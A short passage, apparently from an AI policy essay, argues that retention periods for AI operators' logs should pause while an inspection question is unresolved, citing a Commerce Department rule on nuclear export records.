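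Any of these retention periods should pause while a question is unresolved. The US Commerce Department already bars companies from destroying nuclear export records that an agency has requested. For AI, the ban should also apply when an operator has refused inspectors access. Otherwise, the operator could keep inspectors out until it was allowed to delete the logs.
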